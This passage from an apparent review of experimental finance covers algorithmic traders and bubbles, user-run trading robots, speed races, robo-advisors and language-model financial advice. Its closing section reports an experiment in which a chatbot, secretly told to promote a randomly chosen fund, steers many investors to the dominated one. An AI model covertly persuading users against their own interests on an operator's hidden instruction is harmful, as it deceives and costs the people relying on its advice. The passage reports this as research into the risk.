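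The estimated β is −0.248 for the possible-algorithm markets and 0.048 for the humans-only markets. The difference is about 0.30, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.15 to 0.44, meaning that the true difference lies in that range with 95 per cent probability if the model is right. If the average price is 50 units above value, the model predicts a price about 15 units lower when people think an algorithm may be present than in a humans-only market.

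Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds that the effect has this direction at 20,000 to 1, which probably overstates the certainty. Their model accounts for some markets having higher or lower prices throughout, but not for some groups of six happening to produce bigger bubbles than others, and they had only twelve markets in each condition. They also report smaller price jumps and quicker trading in the possible-algorithm markets, but the intervals for both differences include zero.

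After two markets, Farjam and Kirchkamp asked the 72 people in the possible-algorithm markets whether an algorithm had been active, and 13 said yes. They take this as a sign that they had created real uncertainty, but it also means that by the end most participants had stopped believing an algorithm was active, or had never believed it.

The experiment also had no group that traded without hearing about algorithms. The possibility of an algorithm may have made people more careful, or people may have speculated more boldly once they learned that the trader in the word cloud would be absent. The researchers recruited only men, to reduce differences in risk-taking, so the result may not carry over to a mixed group.

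### Announcements that had other effects

Jacob-Leal and Hanaki (2024), in *Algorithmic trading, what if it is just an illusion?*, also ran markets in which only people traded, but they told some participants which strategy to expect. One group learned that a spoofing algorithm might be present. For example, a spoofer places a large buy order that is not meant to be filled, cancels it shortly afterwards and sells at the price it has pushed up. Another group learned that there might be a market maker, which posts offers to buy and to sell and so makes trading easier for everyone. The instructions for a comparison group did not mention algorithms.

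Expecting a spoofer initially slowed the movement of prices towards the fundamental value. People who expected an algorithm, especially a market maker, started with price forecasts further from that value. The message about a market maker changed how people traded over time and how past prices influenced the prices they offered.

Jacob Leal and Hanaki also reported more volatile forecasts and later first orders in their 2018 working paper, but their main findings did not include an effect on prices. Other researchers still cite it as evidence that an announcement leaves prices unchanged. The 2024 article does not support that conclusion for spoofing, at least in early trading.

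The clearest null result comes from Angerer and colleagues, who tested arbitrage bots in twin-asset markets. No bot traded in 16 of their sessions, but the instructions for eight of these mentioned that a computerised trader might take part. The researchers found no significant difference between these eight sessions and the other eight, whose instructions did not mention one. With so few sessions, they could have missed a moderate effect.

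Grossklags and Schmidt also tested an announcement in their five-asset market, where an arbitrage program did trade. According to Bao and colleagues, they ran the market without the program, with the program trading secretly, and with everybody aware that it was trading. Mispricing was worse with the secret program than without it. When people knew about the program, prices followed fundamental values more closely.

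According to Grossklags and Schmidt, the program took trading opportunities away from people, who then traded less, so prices reflected less of their information. People who knew about the program became more cautious and bid closer to the fundamental values. The same program traded in both versions of the experiment, so knowing about it probably caused the difference. But as Farjam and Kirchkamp point out, only the people in the announced version received any explanation of trading algorithms. That explanation may have changed how they traded, whether or not they thought a program was present.

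### Doubt about the other traders

In the 1988 market, overpaying in the hope of reselling makes sense only if another trader is likely to overpay later. Traders have less reason to expect that from a program if they think it is more rational than a person.

Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017) designed an experiment to separate this doubt about other traders from confusion about the asset. They compared markets in which six people traded with each other to markets in which one person traded with five programs, knowing that all five would buy and sell only at the fundamental value.

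If a share is worth 360, a trader who understands this may still pay 400 in a market of six people, because someone else might pay 450. In a market with five programs that trade at 360, nobody will pay more than that, so paying 400 is a loss. A trader who misunderstands the dividends and believes the share is worth 500 will bid too much in either market. The errors people still make when trading with programs therefore come from confusion, and the additional errors in the market of six people come from uncertainty about what the others will do.

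Bubbles disappeared when one person traded with the five programs. The price alone is a poor test of that person's expectations, though, because the programs were five of the six traders and held it near the asset's value. The researchers also measured expectations by asking participants to forecast prices. Bao and colleagues cautiously conclude that doubt about other traders may explain part of the mispricing in these markets.

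Farjam and Kirchkamp add that three things changed at once: programs replaced people, the human trader knew this, and the human trader knew the programs' exact strategy. A trader who knew that five people would trade only at the fundamental value might have behaved the same way.

An experiment without algorithms also supports this. Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014) asked all participants many control questions about how the market worked and which strategies were rational, but reminded only some groups that the other traders had answered the same questions. Those groups traded less and produced smaller bubbles.

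This mechanism also fits the modest size of the effect in Jena. At most one of the six traders could be an algorithm, so anyone who bought above the fundamental value could still hope to resell to another person.

### Excitement

Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that people may also be calmer when they think they are trading with a machine. Computer game players are more aroused when they know their opponent is human. Andrade, Odean and Lin showed people short videos before a market of the 1988 type and found larger bubbles among those the videos had excited. But Nass and Moon (2000) found that people are polite to computers and return their favours, even while insisting that doing so makes no sense. If traders also treat programs as people out of habit, believing that they are trading with a machine should make no difference.

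Cominelli, Rho and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, measured traders' emotions directly in an experiment at the University of Pisa. Each market had eight traders: eight people, four people and four programs, or one person and seven programs. Participants knew how many of the traders were programs. In the mixed markets, two of the programs were market makers and the others were noise traders, which imitate inexperienced people. Each group traded one asset whose value stayed constant and another whose value fell. After every fifth period, the researchers asked participants how they felt. They also recorded participants' pulse and skin conductance with finger sensors and analysed their faces with software.

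The evidence that people are calmer when they trade with algorithms is mixed. Skin sensors recorded stronger reactions to events in the all-human markets, but higher underlying arousal when four people traded with four programs. Face-reading software rated people who traded alone with seven programs as angrier and more attentive than people in the all-human markets, and as less sad and bored. The participants' own answers showed almost no differences.

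Bubbles were larger in the markets with more programs. For the asset with the falling value, the average gap between price and value, as a percentage of value, was 95 points larger when half the traders were programs than when all were people. With seven programs, it was another 64 points larger. For the constant-value asset, the differences were small, and only one of the three comparisons was statistically significant.

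The researchers had predicted larger bubbles, because the noise traders were built to behave like beginners. Emotions explained little of the gap between the all-human markets and those with seven programs. Cominelli and colleagues estimated that changes in the balance of the nervous system, measured from the pulse, accounted for 0.11 of the total gap of 1.60. The estimate from skin conductance had the opposite sign and could be due to chance.

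Only three sessions were all-human, while twelve had a single person. The tests also treat the 15 periods of a session as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The noise traders placed real orders, so the results mix the effect of people's beliefs with the effect of bad orders. To test whether calm explains the Jena result, researchers would have to use the same sensors on people who expect an algorithm in a market that has none.

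### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what participants knew, and in what the comparison group knew.

| Experiment | What traders learned | What the comparison group learned | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farjam and Kirchkamp | An algorithm like the one in the word cloud might trade | Same word cloud, but no algorithm would trade | Closer to value |
| Jacob-Leal and Hanaki, spoofing | A spoofer might trade | Nothing about algorithms | Slower approach to value at first |
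| Jacob-Leal and Hanaki, market making | A market maker might trade | Nothing about algorithms | Early forecasts further from value |
| Angerer and colleagues | A program of unknown strategy might trade | Nothing about algorithms | No significant difference |
| Grossklags and Schmidt | An arbitrage program was trading | Nothing, although the program was trading | Closer to value |
| Akiyama and colleagues | Five programs would trade at the fundamental value | The other five traders were people | No bubbles |

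Akiyama and colleagues and Jacob-Leal and Hanaki both described the program's strategy to participants, but their results point in opposite directions, so whether experimenters describe the strategy does not explain the differences. The type of strategy they describe may matter more. People who know that a program trades at the fundamental value have a reason to expect sensible prices, while people who know they face a spoofer have a reason to distrust the prices they see. Traders who know about a market maker learn little about where the price should be, because it posts offers on both sides of the current price. If the experimenters say nothing about the strategy, some people may imagine a rational program and others a predatory one, and the effects may cancel out.

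This account fits all six rows, but it rests mainly on comparisons between laboratories. Only Jacob-Leal and Hanaki changed the strategy while keeping the rest of the market the same, and the price effect they emphasise is for spoofing, the strategy people have most reason to worry about.

The effect of framing is harder to judge. Bao and colleagues suggest that a picture such as a word cloud may affect people differently from a verbal explanation. They also note that Jacob-Leal and Hanaki's instructions described the spoofer as a program that takes advantage of human traders. None of these researchers presented the same strategy in different ways, so we can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the strategy.

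Market design cannot explain why Farjam and Kirchkamp's results conflict with those of Jacob-Leal and Hanaki, because both studies used a single asset of the 1988 type. It may help explain the null result of Angerer and colleagues, whose participants could borrow cash and sell shares they did not own. Their assets traded below fundamental value on average. If expecting an algorithm mainly discourages people from overpaying in the hope of reselling, there was less overpayment to reduce in those markets.

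In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues distinguish the Jena result from their own market on other grounds, saying that mispricing in Jena consisted of simple arbitrage opportunities. That description fits the twin assets that Angerer and colleagues used, but the Jena traders had only one asset, so they could not lock in a profit by selling it at an inflated price and buying a twin.

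Farjam and Kirchkamp propose reducing bubbles by reminding human traders that algorithms are also in the market. In the Jena experiment, the reminder included a description written by participants' peers, and people could compare it with an explicit promise that no algorithm would trade. Investors on a real exchange have no such promise. They can assume that algorithms are present, but their owners keep the strategies secret, and a reminder might make some investors think of spoofers. Farjam and Kirchkamp also warn that real algorithms may cause bubbles of their own by trading with people or each other, which could outweigh any benefit from more careful human trading.

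## Traders who run their own robots

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the algorithms and decided when the algorithms traded. On real exchanges, people choose a trading program, choose its settings and switch it off when they want. Asparouhova and colleagues were the first to let participants do the same in a market that usually produces bubbles. They ran the experiment at two Australian universities between 2017 and 2023.

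The market followed the 1988 design, with eight traders and a share whose fundamental value fell from $7.50 to $0.50 in experimental dollars. Everyone could trade by hand, and in most sessions they could also launch two types of robot. A maker robot kept standing offers to buy, sell or both at prices its user had chosen. A taker robot traded as soon as someone else offered a price at least as good as the one its user had chosen. Traders could not tell whether an order came from a person or a robot.

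### Why planning ahead might shrink bubbles

Traders who launch a robot have to name a price in advance, which makes them think about situations they have not met yet. Game theorists sometimes get a similar effect by asking players to write down a complete plan before a game starts. Asparouhova and colleagues expected most people to name a price close to the fundamental value, which everybody knows, because someone who buys below it and sells above it can expect a profit whatever the other traders do. If enough people set their robots this way, the robots would buy any share that was too cheap and sell to anyone who bid too much, and a bubble could not grow.

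Being unable to change the plan could help or hurt. People who can't stop a robot have more reason to choose its price carefully, but they also can't correct a mistake. The researchers therefore ran three versions:

- In seven sessions, users could stop and replace their robots at any time.
- In three sessions, a robot ran until the end of the period once its user had started it.
- In three sessions, the same rule applied, and anyone who did not launch a robot within a set time paid a penalty.

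In four more sessions, participants traded only by hand. The researchers expected the smallest bubbles in the second version. They were less sure about the third, because the penalty might rush people into bad choices.

### Bubbles as large as before

| | By hand only | Robots users could stop | Robots users could not stop | Compulsory robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Average price minus value, in cents | 117 | 84 | 57 | 81 |
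| Average distance from value, in cents | 179 | 172 | 209 | 161 |
| Robots launched per period | – | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

In all four versions, prices started too low, reached the fundamental value around period 5, rose far above it until about period 10 and fell back by the end. The first row of prices looks better with robots only because prices in the robot sessions began further below value. The average distance from value shows no consistent improvement, and none of the differences between versions in either row is statistically significant. Participants knew that others could run robots, but this had no visible effect on prices, whereas in Jena the mere possibility of an algorithm had brought prices closer to value.

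The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The estimated effect of robots that users could stop is a 7-cent reduction in the average distance from value, with a standard error of 18 cents. This is compatible with anything from a 43-cent reduction, about a quarter of the distance in the manual sessions, to a 29-cent increase. The true range is probably wider, because the estimate treats the 15 periods of a session as separate observations.

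The manual sessions differ from the robot sessions in other ways too. All four manual sessions took place at Monash University in 2017. Four robot sessions took place at the University of Melbourne that year, and the other nine at Monash in 2022 and 2023, so no robot session matches a manual one in both place and year. For the later sessions, the researchers also moved the robots into the main trading screen, replaced paper instructions with a video and changed the length of the periods. They ran only four manual sessions because bubbles are well established in this design. That is a good reason to expect bubbles in a manual market, but it doesn't help much in judging whether bubbles with robots are slightly smaller or larger.

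### Early crashes and hidden robots

Until about period 10, the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell) was wider in the robot sessions than in the manual sessions. Robots also made sudden crashes and surges several times as common, particularly in the first period. The researchers counted a price change within a period as a crash or surge if it was more than two standard deviations from the session's average change.

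The researchers blame poor coordination, as traders tried out different prices before they knew what others would do. In the first robot session, participants launched 35 robots in the opening period, although only about five were running at any moment. People kept stopping and replacing them, and the price jumped about. But crashes and surges were significantly more frequent than in the manual sessions only in the version where robots were compulsory. Users there could not stop a robot during a period, so constant replacement cannot be the cause, and hastily chosen prices are a more likely explanation.

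Robots took part in two thirds to four fifths of all trades, though in one session the share was below half. About 40 per cent of the robots people launched were takers. On real exchanges, takers start only about one in five trades involving robots, according to one estimate from 2013. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one counts launches and the other trades, but the difference points to a gap in exchange records, which omit taker robots that never find a good enough price. Asparouhova and colleagues warn that in a crisis many such robots could start trading at once, with no warning in past trading data.

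Data from real exchanges can also mislead economists about prices. Economists who can't observe an asset's fundamental value often test whether price changes over long intervals vary as much as a random walk would imply. When the researchers ran these variance ratio tests on their own markets, where they knew the fundamental value, the tests gave the wrong answer about mispricing.

### Who earned more

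As in the twin-asset market, trading could not raise average earnings. In a simple comparison, people who used robots more did not earn more than others. But when the researchers considered several aspects of robot use together, each additional robot launched was associated with earnings 1.78 higher, and each additional percentage point of a person's trading that went through robots was associated with earnings 1.44 lower. The people who earned the most launched robots but still did much of their trading by hand.

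The article gives these amounts in cents, but the unit is probably dollars. Earnings averaged 248 dollars and varied by 70 dollars from person to person, so an effect of a few cents would be impossible to detect in a group of 90. The analysis explains only 9 per cent of the differences in earnings. The researchers acknowledge that skill could account for the pattern, since people who know when to launch a robot may also be good at trading by hand. Other participants do not seem to have learned much from their results. Using a robot in one period strongly predicted using one in the next, but making a profit did not.

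These robots could not compare a price with the asset's value. If a user expected to resell at $9 and set a robot to pay $8 for a share worth $5, the robot paid $8. It saved its user from having to watch the market, but it carried out the user's plan even when the plan was mistaken. Planning ahead would have reduced the bubbles only if it had led people to better prices, and the results give little sign that it did.

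### Robots that calculate the user's valuation

A related experiment gave users robots that could not make this kind of mistake. Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *For Better or For Worse*, had participants trade a stock, A, while holding a fixed amount of another stock, B. Some started with many shares of A and others with few or none. The payoff formula rewarded balanced holdings, so each additional share of A was worth less to its owner than the one before. For someone with 160 shares of B, the value of one more share of A was

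1.32 − 0.004 × (shares of A already held).

A person with no shares of A would therefore value the first share at 1.32, while a person with 160 would value another at 0.68. A trade at any price in between would benefit both. Once the second person has sold 80 shares to the first person, both value another share at 1.00, and no further trade would benefit both.

The robots repeated this calculation after every trade. Users chose only whether the robot made or took offers and how wide a spread it kept around the valuation. With a spread of 0.10, a maker robot for the person without any A would first bid 1.27, and a taker robot would buy at 1.27 or less. Every robot trade raised the user's payoff, whatever the user chose.

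In six sessions, 72 participants traded by hand for two rounds and could use a robot in the next eight. They realised 55 per cent of the possible gains in the manual rounds and 84 per cent in the robot rounds. Bid-ask spreads were wider with robots, but final prices were closer to the efficient price. The number of trades hardly changed, because more people both bought and sold A in the manual rounds, which left the shares badly distributed.

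| Group, by results in the manual rounds | Share of possible gains, by hand | Share of possible gains, with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 5% | 74% |
| Middle third | 54% | 81% |
| Strongest third | 108% | 98% |

Figures above 100 per cent mean that people gained at the expense of others. The table exaggerates how much the robots helped weak traders, because the researchers sorted people by their results in just two rounds. The weakest third therefore includes some who were unlucky and would have done better later anyway. The manual rounds also always came first, so some of the overall improvement may come from practice. An increase from 55 to 84 per cent is large enough that the robots probably explain much of it, but this design can't show how much.

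As Corgnet and colleagues point out, these robots raised welfare by design. In the bubble market, users had to supply the price, and so had to judge what the share was worth and what others might pay for it later. Here the program supplied the valuation, and no one could profit from a bubble in the stock. Users no longer had to make much of the judgement that went wrong in the bubble market, and in that respect the program was closer to a robo-advisor that builds a portfolio for its client.

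Users could still reduce the total gains by setting wide spreads to keep more for themselves. In a version of the theory with two traders, one sets a maker robot with a spread so wide that it captures most of the benefit, and the other accepts its prices with no spread. They trade half as many shares as would maximize the total gains, and lose a quarter of those gains. Participants chose much narrower spreads than the theory predicts. Makers set 0.17 on average, although they could go up to 0.50.

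### Paying for speed

A market can reward wasteful strategies even when every robot has the correct asset value. Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, tested this in a market where the asset's value was public and jumped at random times. Computer-generated investors also arrived at random to buy or sell one unit. Six participants each ran a robot, which they could switch at any time between acting as a market maker, acting as a sniper and staying out of the market. They could also pay an ongoing fee to cut its reaction time from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds.

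Suppose an asset is worth 100 and a market maker offers to buy at 99.80 and sell at 100.20. The maker earns 0.20 when an investor buys. If the value jumps to 101, a sniper can buy at the stale price of 100.20 and gain 0.80 at the maker's expense. Under continuous trading, the sniper succeeds if it reaches the offer before the maker changes it. Corgnet and colleagues' market-order algorithm took people's stale offers in this way.

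Budish, Cramton and Shim, whose 2015 model the experiment follows, showed who pays for this race. Suppose all N traders buy speed at a cost of c per second. One is a maker and the rest are snipers. After a jump, their messages reach the exchange together and it processes them in random order, so each has a 1 in N chance of being first. If I is the maker's income from investors per second and L the average loss per second that stale offers make possible, competition continues until nobody makes a profit:

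maker: I − L × (N − 1) / N = c

each sniper: L / N = c

The second line gives L = N × c, and putting this into the first gives I = N × c, so investors pay for everybody's speed through the spread. In the calmest version of the experiment, an investor arrives every three seconds on average and the predicted cost to each is 0.162. That comes to 0.054 per second, which is the cost of speed for 5.4 traders at 0.01 per second each. This speed doesn't give the market useful information any sooner, because the value is already public.

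A frequent batch auction removes most of the reason to be fast. In the experiment, the exchange collected orders for three seconds and then cleared them together at a single price. Speed helped only if the value jumped during a 0.4-second window shortly before each clearing, when a fast robot could still react and a slow one could not. The theory predicts that all six traders will become makers, none will buy speed and the spread will fall to zero.

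Aldrich and López Vargas ran 24 markets, four for each combination of trading rule and market condition. One of the three conditions was calm. In the other two, the asset's value jumped four times as often. One of these had few investors. The other had many, and speed cost about twice as much there.

| | Calm: continuous | Calm: batch | Volatile, few investors: continuous | Volatile, few investors: batch | Volatile, many investors: continuous | Volatile, many investors: batch |
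|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 54% | 78% | 30% | 79% | 40% | 73% |
| Snipers | 31% | 21% | 58% | 15% | 50% | 14% |
| Bought speed | 56% | 20% | 69% | 32% | 69% | 21% |
| Smallest spread on offer | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Volatility of price changes | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Traders' choices moved toward the predicted ones but did not reach them. Since each maker could offer only one unit, the share of makers also measures liquidity. Batch auctions raised it most in volatile markets, where snipers were the greatest threat to makers under continuous trading. The 0.10 spread in the calm batch markets was the lowest that the software allowed. Prices also stayed closer to the asset's value in batch auctions. Under continuous trading, a burst of jumps led more people to switch to sniping and kept spreads wider for about twenty seconds, but it had neither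 effect in batch markets.

The experiment's software had two faults. Traders in the batch markets saw more information about other people's choices, and the exchange gave priority to earlier orders within a batch when prices were equal. The second fault made speed slightly more useful than it should have been, so it cannot explain why fewer people bought speed. A bigger limitation is that nobody in this market could be wrong about the asset's value. The experiment therefore supports batch auctions as a remedy for the race for speed, but gives no reason to expect them to prevent bubbles.

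Some exchanges use a milder remedy, a speed bump, which briefly delays incoming orders. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) tested speed bumps with groups of three participants, who paid for speed and competed against a simulated market maker. According to Corgnet and colleagues, a bump that delayed everyone except the market maker could discourage spending on speed.

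## Advice from robo-advisors and chatbots to individual investors

The portfolio robots in *For Better or For Worse* calculated what a share was worth to their users and then traded for them. Advisors often leave the trading to the client. A robo-advisor bases its recommendation on the client's answers to questions about goals, savings and attitude to risk, while a chatbot answers whatever the client types. Even when a robo-advisor buys the portfolio itself, the client can overrule it. Advice improves a client's portfolio only if it suits the client and the client acts on it. Many studies examine only one of these conditions, for example by grading a chatbot's recommendations without testing whether anyone would follow them.

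Investors in these studies cannot move prices. In the experiments, researchers fix the returns or draw them at random, and in the field each investor is tiny compared with the market. The results therefore show how advice changes one person's portfolio, but they are not direct evidence about mispricing or bubbles.

### Ten weeks with a robo-advisor

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, tracked people from the time they were offered advice to their final portfolios. In May 2022 they recruited 1,000 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and invited them to join a ten-week investment game. Those who joined would start with £50 of experimental wealth and could divide it among several assets once a week. At the end, the researchers would pick 100 players at random and pay them the value of their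 portfolios.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- In the control version, players chose their own portfolios and heard nothing about an algorithm.
- In the advice-only version, players saw a recommended portfolio each week but had to put it in place themselves.
- In the default version, the algorithm put the recommended portfolio in place each week unless the player overrode it.

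Each week, chance picked one of three equally likely states, which determined what £100 in each asset became:

| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | 280 | 10 | 10 | 100 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | 10 | 280 | 10 | 100 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | 120 | 120 | 36 | 92 | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A represents cash losing value to inflation, though much faster than in reality. A player who kept all £50 in it for ten weeks would end with £17.43. B and C return more on average, but each usually loses 90 per cent, so a cautious player should hold a little of both. With £76 in A and £12 each in B and C, £100 becomes £103.20 in states 1 and 2 and £70.80 in state 3. Putting all £24 into B gives the same average, £92.40, but leaves the player with £135.60 in state 1 and £70.80 in the other two states.

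Asset D can look like a good choice because it beats any other single asset in two states out of three, but a mix of 40 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 30 per cent C beats it in all three, returning 123, 123 and 42.

To tailor the advice, the researchers first had everyone choose one of five lotteries, ranging from a guaranteed 95 pence to a coin toss between 5 pence and just over £2. They used this choice to infer each person's risk aversion and calculate the best portfolio for them. Someone who chose the middle lottery should hold the 76-12-12 mix once C is available, and the most cautious people should keep 93 per cent in A. Players have to rebalance every week, moving money back to the original proportions, because returns change the mix. After state 2, for example, the £12 in B has shrunk to £1.20 and the £12 in C has grown to £33.60.

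About 80 per cent of people signed up in each of the three versions, so the prospect of advice did not increase sign-ups. The versions differed a great deal once people started playing.

| | No advice | Advice only | Advice by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held only asset A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Visited the platform in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
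| Spread risk evenly over B and C | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Average loss against the best portfolio | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row uses certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a risky portfolio is the guaranteed sum that a player would find equally attractive. A loss of £10 means a player's choices over the ten weeks were worth £10 less to them than the best possible choices.

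The sign-up result is weak evidence about real investors, because nobody in the game could lose their own money and joining mostly meant giving up a few minutes a week. *The Double-Edged Mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a chatbot does encourage people to invest. Its 374 participants made investment decisions with a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. Those with a chatbot were more likely than those with a search engine to enter the stock market and to stay in it.

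The first row of the table also overstates how much advice changed people's minds. In the default version, the algorithm always kept some money in the risky assets, so a player who forgot about the game stayed invested. In the other two versions, all the money started in A and stayed there until the player moved it. The difference in money is also often small. For the most cautious players, the recommended portfolio differed from pure cash by only 7 per cent of their wealth.

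The £10 loss depends on Lambrecht and colleagues' model. Following the algorithm gives a loss of zero by construction, and they inferred each person's taste for risk from a single lottery worth a pound or two. If a player chose the safe lottery but enjoyed gambling with the £50, the calculation treats the gambling as a mistake. Still, investing in D is a mistake on any reasonable view, and so is betting on B alone for someone who dislikes risk.

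Comparing the two advised groups avoids most of these problems. Both received the same recommendations, but the group that had to carry them out itself lost £2.82 more. People did not always act on the right answer even when they saw it each week, because adjusting a portfolio takes effort and the gain in any one week looks small. The authors do not expect gains of the same size in real markets, which have fees, trading costs and far more assets.

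Players in the default version still overrode the algorithm in many weeks, and in about 10 per cent of weeks they moved to a worse portfolio. Overriding was more common after state 3, in which every risky asset loses money, and after D became available. One player wrote to the researchers that D was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that they would overrule the bot from then on. The algorithm gave no reasons for its recommendations, so this player had no way to discover the mix that beats D.

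### When people accept a machine's advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a program's judgement in favour of a human's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make errors. The same researchers reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm.

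According to Lambrecht and colleagues, studies of investment decisions are just as divided. Participants in an experiment by Holzmeister and co-authors (2022) preferred to delegate to an algorithm rather than a person, while Germann and Merkle (2022) found no strong preference either way. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2025) offer an explanation based on traders' own results rather than a general attitude to machines. In their experiment, whether traders adopted the algorithm depended mainly on how well they had traded alone compared with how well they had traded with its advice.

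That rule makes sense if results reflect investing skill, but over a few periods they mostly reflect luck. Investors who use it abandon sound advice after a bad draw, as the overrides after state 3 suggest, and follow reckless advice after a good one. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) let people in an experimental market copy one another's portfolios, and many copied investors who had succeeded by taking a lot of risk. Lambrecht and colleagues speculate that investors who could choose among several robo-advisors with different past earnings would do the same.

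Investors seem less resistant to advice from chatbots. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional in three experiments with real payments. They were more likely to follow the recommendations from ChatGPT.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment in which a large European savings bank gave some customers advice produced by AI alone and others advice on which a human banker had the final say. The study found that bankers did not spoil the AI's output by overriding it for no good reason. Customers were more willing to follow the advice when a banker had taken part, which suggests that they still value a human adviser alongside the program. This result is compatible with Merkle's, which came from comparing a machine with a person, not with a machine and a person together.

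Investors often don't use good advice, whatever its source. Bhattacharya and co-authors (2012) studied a bank that offered its customers unbiased portfolio advice. The advice improved the portfolios of those who followed it, but it made no significant difference overall among the customers who received it.

### What language models recommend

A robo-advisor applies fixed rules, so clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. A language model writes a new answer each time and has no programmed rule for weighing a client's age against their income, so researchers have tested whether its recommendations suit the client.

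In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 language models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors who differed in characteristics such as risk preference, home country and gender. The models generally recommended suitable portfolios that would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. The researchers found no sign that the models treated men and women differently, but the portfolios held too many shares from the investor's own country (home bias). The comparison with past returns somewhat overstates the models' skill, because they learned from text that describes which companies did well.

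*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) is more critical. The rules for human advisers require them to consider both a client's willingness and capacity to take risk. Capacity depends on income, savings, how soon the client needs the money, and how easily they could raise cash. Ross and Lo found that language models based their recommendations mainly on the client's reported risk tolerance and hardly responded to the other inputs, a failure they call heuristic collapse.

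Suppose two people both say they are comfortable with risk, but one is 30 with a secure salary and the other is 68 and needs the money in two years. An adviser who considers only their stated tolerance would recommend the same portfolio to both, but a fall in share prices would do the older client far more harm. People also report their risk tolerance inaccurately, so the models were relying on unreliable answers. Models that could search the web took more of the client's circumstances into account, though gaps remained.

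The finding by Fieberg and colleagues that language models adapt to the client is compatible with the finding that they ignore most of the client's situation. A model that reacts strongly to stated risk preferences will look adaptable in a test that varies only those preferences, but will fail one that also varies income and time horizon. Rule-based services can have the opposite weakness. The robo-advisor studied by Scherer and Lehner (2021) based its recommendations mainly on the client's goals and time horizon and gave little weight to risk preferences.

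*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and found that each has its own default attitude to risk. Without information about the client, GPT leaned towards risky investments but gave the least consistent answers, Gemini was moderately risky and very consistent, and Llama was more cautious. All three adjusted, by different amounts, when the researchers described a client's age, wealth, experience or risk tolerance. An investor who leaves out these details therefore gets a portfolio that reflects the chatbot's default.

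Baeckström and Matkovskyy (*Financial advice behavior*, 2025) gave language models and professional advisers the same client descriptions and compared their recommendations. The models' recommendations differed systematically from the professionals' and varied by model and prompt. Differing from professionals does not necessarily make the models' advice worse, since Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that many human advisers hold mistaken beliefs about investing and buy the same expensive products they recommend to clients.

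### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

A chatbot that can identify good products is of little use to investors if the company that runs it wants it to sell other ones. Such conflicts of interest long predate chatbots. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), for example, found that Indian insurance agents who worked for commission recommended products that were worse for the customer in every respect.

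Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how well a chatbot can do the same. About 2,300 of their 3,700 participants were investors, and the rest played banks or human advisers. An investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided once, at the start, how many to put into an index fund each period. The fund's index rose by 30 per cent with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise fell by 10 per cent. Only after this decision did investors learn the fees of the two companies that offered the fund:

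- Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9 per cent of the final value.
- Provider B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3 per cent of the final value.

Both funds followed the same index, so an investor who put in x units per period would end up with

A: 0.91 × (x − 2) × index growth

B: 0.97 × (x − 6) × index growth.

For x = 45, these come to 39.13 and 37.83 times the growth of the index, so A is better. For x = 100, they are 89.18 and 91.18, so B is better. The two are equal at x = 66.7. The growth term is the same for both funds, so the better fund is better whatever the index does and however the investor feels about risk. Economists say the better fund dominates the other.

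Investors then chose a provider, with or without advice. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had access to the fees and the investor's x. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which provider was better, it picked the right one in 99 per cent of 1,000 cases. In the experiment, they instructed it to promote provider A or B, chosen at random, but gave it no arguments to use. They did not tell investors about the instruction.

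| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot described as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person earning a commission | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described financial adviser earning a commission | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64 per cent chose the better fund. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised this share by about 24 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by 29.

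The neutral and bank-owned chatbots differed in what investors knew about them. In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider the chatbot was promoting. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. The researchers expected this to make them more sceptical, but it made no measurable difference. The margin of error for the chatbot promoting the worse fund is about eight points either way, so there could still be a modest effect.

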